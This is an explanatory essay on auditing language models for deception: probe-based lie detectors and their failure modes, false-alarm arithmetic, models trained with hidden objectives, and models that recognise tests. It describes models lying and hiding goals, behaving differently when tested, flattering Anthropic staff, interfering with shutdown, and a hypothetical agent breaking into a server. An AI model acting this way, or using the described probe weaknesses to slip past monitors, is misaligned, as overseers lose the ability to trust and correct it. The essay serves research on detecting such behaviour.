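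The main concern in such an audit is strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player who bluffs is different, because she would play the hand another way if she expected her opponent to see through the bluff. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and such a model is probably more like the opossum than the poker player. To find out, researchers would have to change what Alice seems to know and see whether the model adapts its answers.

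Role play makes labelling even harder. In one example from MASK, a widely used set of honesty tests, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, where a security breach has just occurred. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro says that they are. It also describes its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, which suggests that it took the prompt as a request for fiction. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, although a model writing fiction isn't lying when its character does.

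A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. When Gemini was playing the characters in MASK, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always got it to name its real maker. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its false statement about who made it was an honest mistake, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training her detector on a wrong label.

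Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view of belief, but find it hard to apply to language models. We can often work out what an animal believes because we know roughly what it wants, but we are unsure about both the beliefs and the wants of a language model. A chatbot's actions also consist almost entirely of statements, so we can rarely catch it doing something that contradicts what it says. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about coding agents, which can say one thing and do another.

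Even with correct labels, a lie detector might fail on new cases, because different lies may have no internal mechanism in common. Smith and colleagues give the example of a program that often uses a certain tactic without representing it, because each use comes from a separate search through possible moves. Dennett's chess program that brings its queen out early is a similar case. If a model's lies were like that, they would form a pattern in its behaviour, but the activations behind them would be close to what Ramsey and colleagues call a "chaotically disjunctive" class.

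### Deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of cases in which one system prompt called for honesty and the other for deception. They scored each answer by averaging the probe's readings over the answer's tokens. They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

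Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from readings on single tokens, pooled across all ordinary answers, but the original paper described a threshold for whole answers. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

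Pairs of prompts also have a weakness that no choice of threshold can fix. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points out that if two conditions differ only in their system prompts, a probe can learn any difference in style that the prompts produce. For example, a model told to deceive may write more stiffly, and a detector of stiff writing would then score well without detecting deception.

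Cooney and colleagues wanted examples with good evidence that a model believed the opposite of what it said. They trained 13 models, of seven types, to hide something. One type treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, this model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and chooses the feminine form *allée*. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies it. The researchers kept only answers where the belief was visible in the reasoning. They also checked whether the models used the hidden gender in tasks unlike those in training. Models built on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

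They then compared four detectors. The first was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The second, which they developed, reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to "did you lie?" The third looks for patterns in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked fifty unrelated questions. The fourth is another language model that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

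| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Model that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The last detector's score is inflated because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. This is part of a wider circularity, because showing that a model is lying requires first showing what it really believes, and any way of doing that is already a kind of lie detector. So researchers can test detectors only on lies that somebody can catch another way, which excludes the lies that worry auditors most.

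For the models trained to lie, the original probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, yet it scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer 75% of the time. The activations therefore still carried some information about lying, but the threshold was in the wrong place. An auditor could correct the threshold using labelled lies from the new model, but she usually won't have any.

Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender instructions to an untrained model in a prompt. The original probe still did no better than chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. Their own probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version and did worse on the trained one, which suggests that training changed the state the probe relied on. Prompted lies were easier to detect in larger and more capable models, but nobody knows whether this is also true of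 trained lies.

A detector can also be useful without reading the speaker's beliefs. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes on the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of Gemini agents at work. The probe for falsification scored records containing falsification above records without it about 98% of the time. Falsification may therefore be recognisable from the record, but GLM's activations are no evidence of what Gemini believed.

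### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate lie detector gives mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Of 100,000 answers, 100 would be lies and 99,900 would be honest. The detector would catch 95 lies and flag 999 honest answers, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, would be right.

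Suppose that on a new model the same detector catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest answers. It would catch 60 lies and raise 2,997 false alarms, so only 2.0% of its alarms would be correct. The share of lies caught has fallen by about a third, but the share of alarms that are correct has fallen by more than three quarters, mostly because false alarms have tripled.

The general formula is

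share of alarms that are right = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

where *r* is the share of answers that are lies, *t* the share of lies the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest answers it flags. When lies are rare, nearly everything depends on the ratio *t*/*f*, which is 95 in the first case and 20 in the second. For half the alarms to be right, about one answer in 96 would have to be a lie in the first case, and one in 21 in the second.

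A stricter threshold doesn't always make a probe's alarms more reliable. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when researchers set it to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they set it to flag 1%. The ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate fell from about 28 to 19. If these were rates for single answers and one answer in 1,000 were false, the stricter setting would reduce the share of alarms that were correct from 2.8% to 1.9%. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because one task can involve many turns. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, an honest agent would set off at least one in about a third of its twenty-turn tasks.

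A weak detector can still be useful. Even at 2.0%, a flagged answer is twenty times as likely to be a lie as an answer picked at random, so an auditor with time to read 3,000 answers should start with the flagged ones. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors: that they will be one tool among several. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the detectors respond to lying or to something that often accompanies it.

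The strong hope is that a lie detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Suppose an auditor gives a 20% chance that a model has this belief and would lie about it. She asks, the model says no, and the detector doesn't flag the answer. If the detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, she should lower her estimate to 1.2%, which is below the 5% threshold. If it catches 60% and wrongly flags 3%, she should lower it only to 9.3%. Rephrasing the question may not help, because whatever hid the lie the first time may hide it again. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach of current methods.

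### Hidden objectives

An audit can succeed without a lie detector. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

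The teams could have reported much of what they found without mentioning belief, by listing the model's odd behaviours and the biases they exploited. Ascribing beliefs becomes useful for predicting what the model will do next. Marks and colleagues had taught the model about more biases than they trained it to exploit, and it went on to exploit some of the others too. Suppose it had read that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, but had never been rewarded for adding any. A list of its past behaviour would give no reason to expect it to add chocolate, but "It wants high ratings, and believes that chocolate earns them" would. Cooney and colleagues consider this generalisation some of the best evidence of belief in any model that researchers have trained to deceive.

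The model's own answers about itself would have been much less useful. Cooney and colleagues asked 22 yes-or-no questions of a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to replicate this experiment. It answered yes to having a "hidden objective" but no to having a "secret objective", and its answers wrongly indicated that it secretly aimed to take over the world. The ordinary Llama model, which had no such training, also answered yes to having a hidden objective, so that answer would not have helped an auditor tell which model had been tampered with.

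A successor, AuditBench, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), contains models with 14 hidden behaviours, in four versions each, all trained not to confess. One invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another gives uncritical praise to users who seem to work at Anthropic. Cooney and colleagues note that the designers checked only that the models behave as intended. That check is enough if an auditor's task is to discover the behaviour, but it wouldn't justify her in saying that the flattering model "believes the user works at Anthropic", because the model might be responding only to the company's name. She could test this with a user who never names the company but describes work that only its staff would do, and with another who names it only to complain about it.

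### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

If a model behaves well only when it believes it is being tested, the audit's other results become less reliable, including tests of lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model could tell easily detected lies during an evaluation and save subtler ones for real use.

Models can tell some tests from ordinary work. Smith and colleagues showed several of Google's models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models judged most of them implausible, and far less plausible than prompts collected from real developers. When asked what job the person who wrote each MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested AI safety researcher. But these questions may have led the models to look for signs of a test that they might not look for when simply responding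 to the prompts.

A probe avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't have to ask the model anything. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate prompts that looked like tests from prompts that looked like real use, then checked them on published benchmark questions and real users' requests. The design is sensible, but benchmark questions are usually tidy and self-contained, while people's requests to chatbots are often neither, so a probe could succeed by detecting style alone. A harder check would use real requests copied into a test and tidy exam questions sent by real students.

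If removing the state that the probe detects makes the model behave less carefully, the auditor has good reason to distrust the model's earlier good behaviour, even if she can't tell whether the state is a belief, an acceptance or part of a role.

Working out a motive after something has gone wrong is harder still. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's server during a security exercise. It may have believed that the server was part of the exercise, or known that it wasn't and wanted the answers stored there, or read its instructions as permission to use any means. The agent's messages might favour one explanation, but messages in a chain of thought may not reflect the real cause. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) faced a similar question about models that had interfered with attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. When the instructions made clear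 that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models stopped interfering, which suggests that they had misunderstood what people wanted. An investigator could likewise rerun the security exercise with a clear statement of which servers were off limits. If the agent no longer broke in, that would suggest that unclear instructions had caused the original break-in. If it still broke in, a misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation.

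### Weaker claims an auditor can make

In many reports, an auditor could replace "the model believes that this is a test" with a claim that is easier to check. The table ranks four such claims by how much she could predict from them.

| Claim about the state | Evidence for it | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe works on new conversations and does better than a classifier that sees only the text | Choose which transcripts to read first |
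| Used | Changing the state changes the model's behaviour as predicted, and similar changes elsewhere don't | Estimate what the model would do without the state |
| Stable | The reading and its effects survive changes of wording, role and conversation | Rely on the result in conversations she hasn't examined |
| Shared across models | The same tests succeed on a new model, with the results predicted in advance | Carry the method over to that model |

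The claims don't strictly build on one another, since a state could be decodable in every model without any model using it. But an auditor would seldom want to know whether models share a state before knowing that the state has some effect.

Published results on lying mostly support the claim at the top of the table. Probes detect prompted lies fairly well, and lies that models were trained to tell less well. The evidence that the state is stable is poor, because the original probe did badly when Cooney and colleagues changed the kind of lie. They also trained new probes for each model, so their scores don't show how well a probe would work on a model it wasn't trained on. There is better evidence that models use the state behind refusals and that different models share it, because researchers have altered it in one model with a direction found in another.

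None of these claims settles whether a state is a belief. An auditor who had checked the first three could report that a probe separates tests from real requests, that removing the state made the model take more risks, and that this still happened when she changed the wording and the model's role. Her colleagues would know that they could rely on these findings, and that nobody had yet tested them on the next model.
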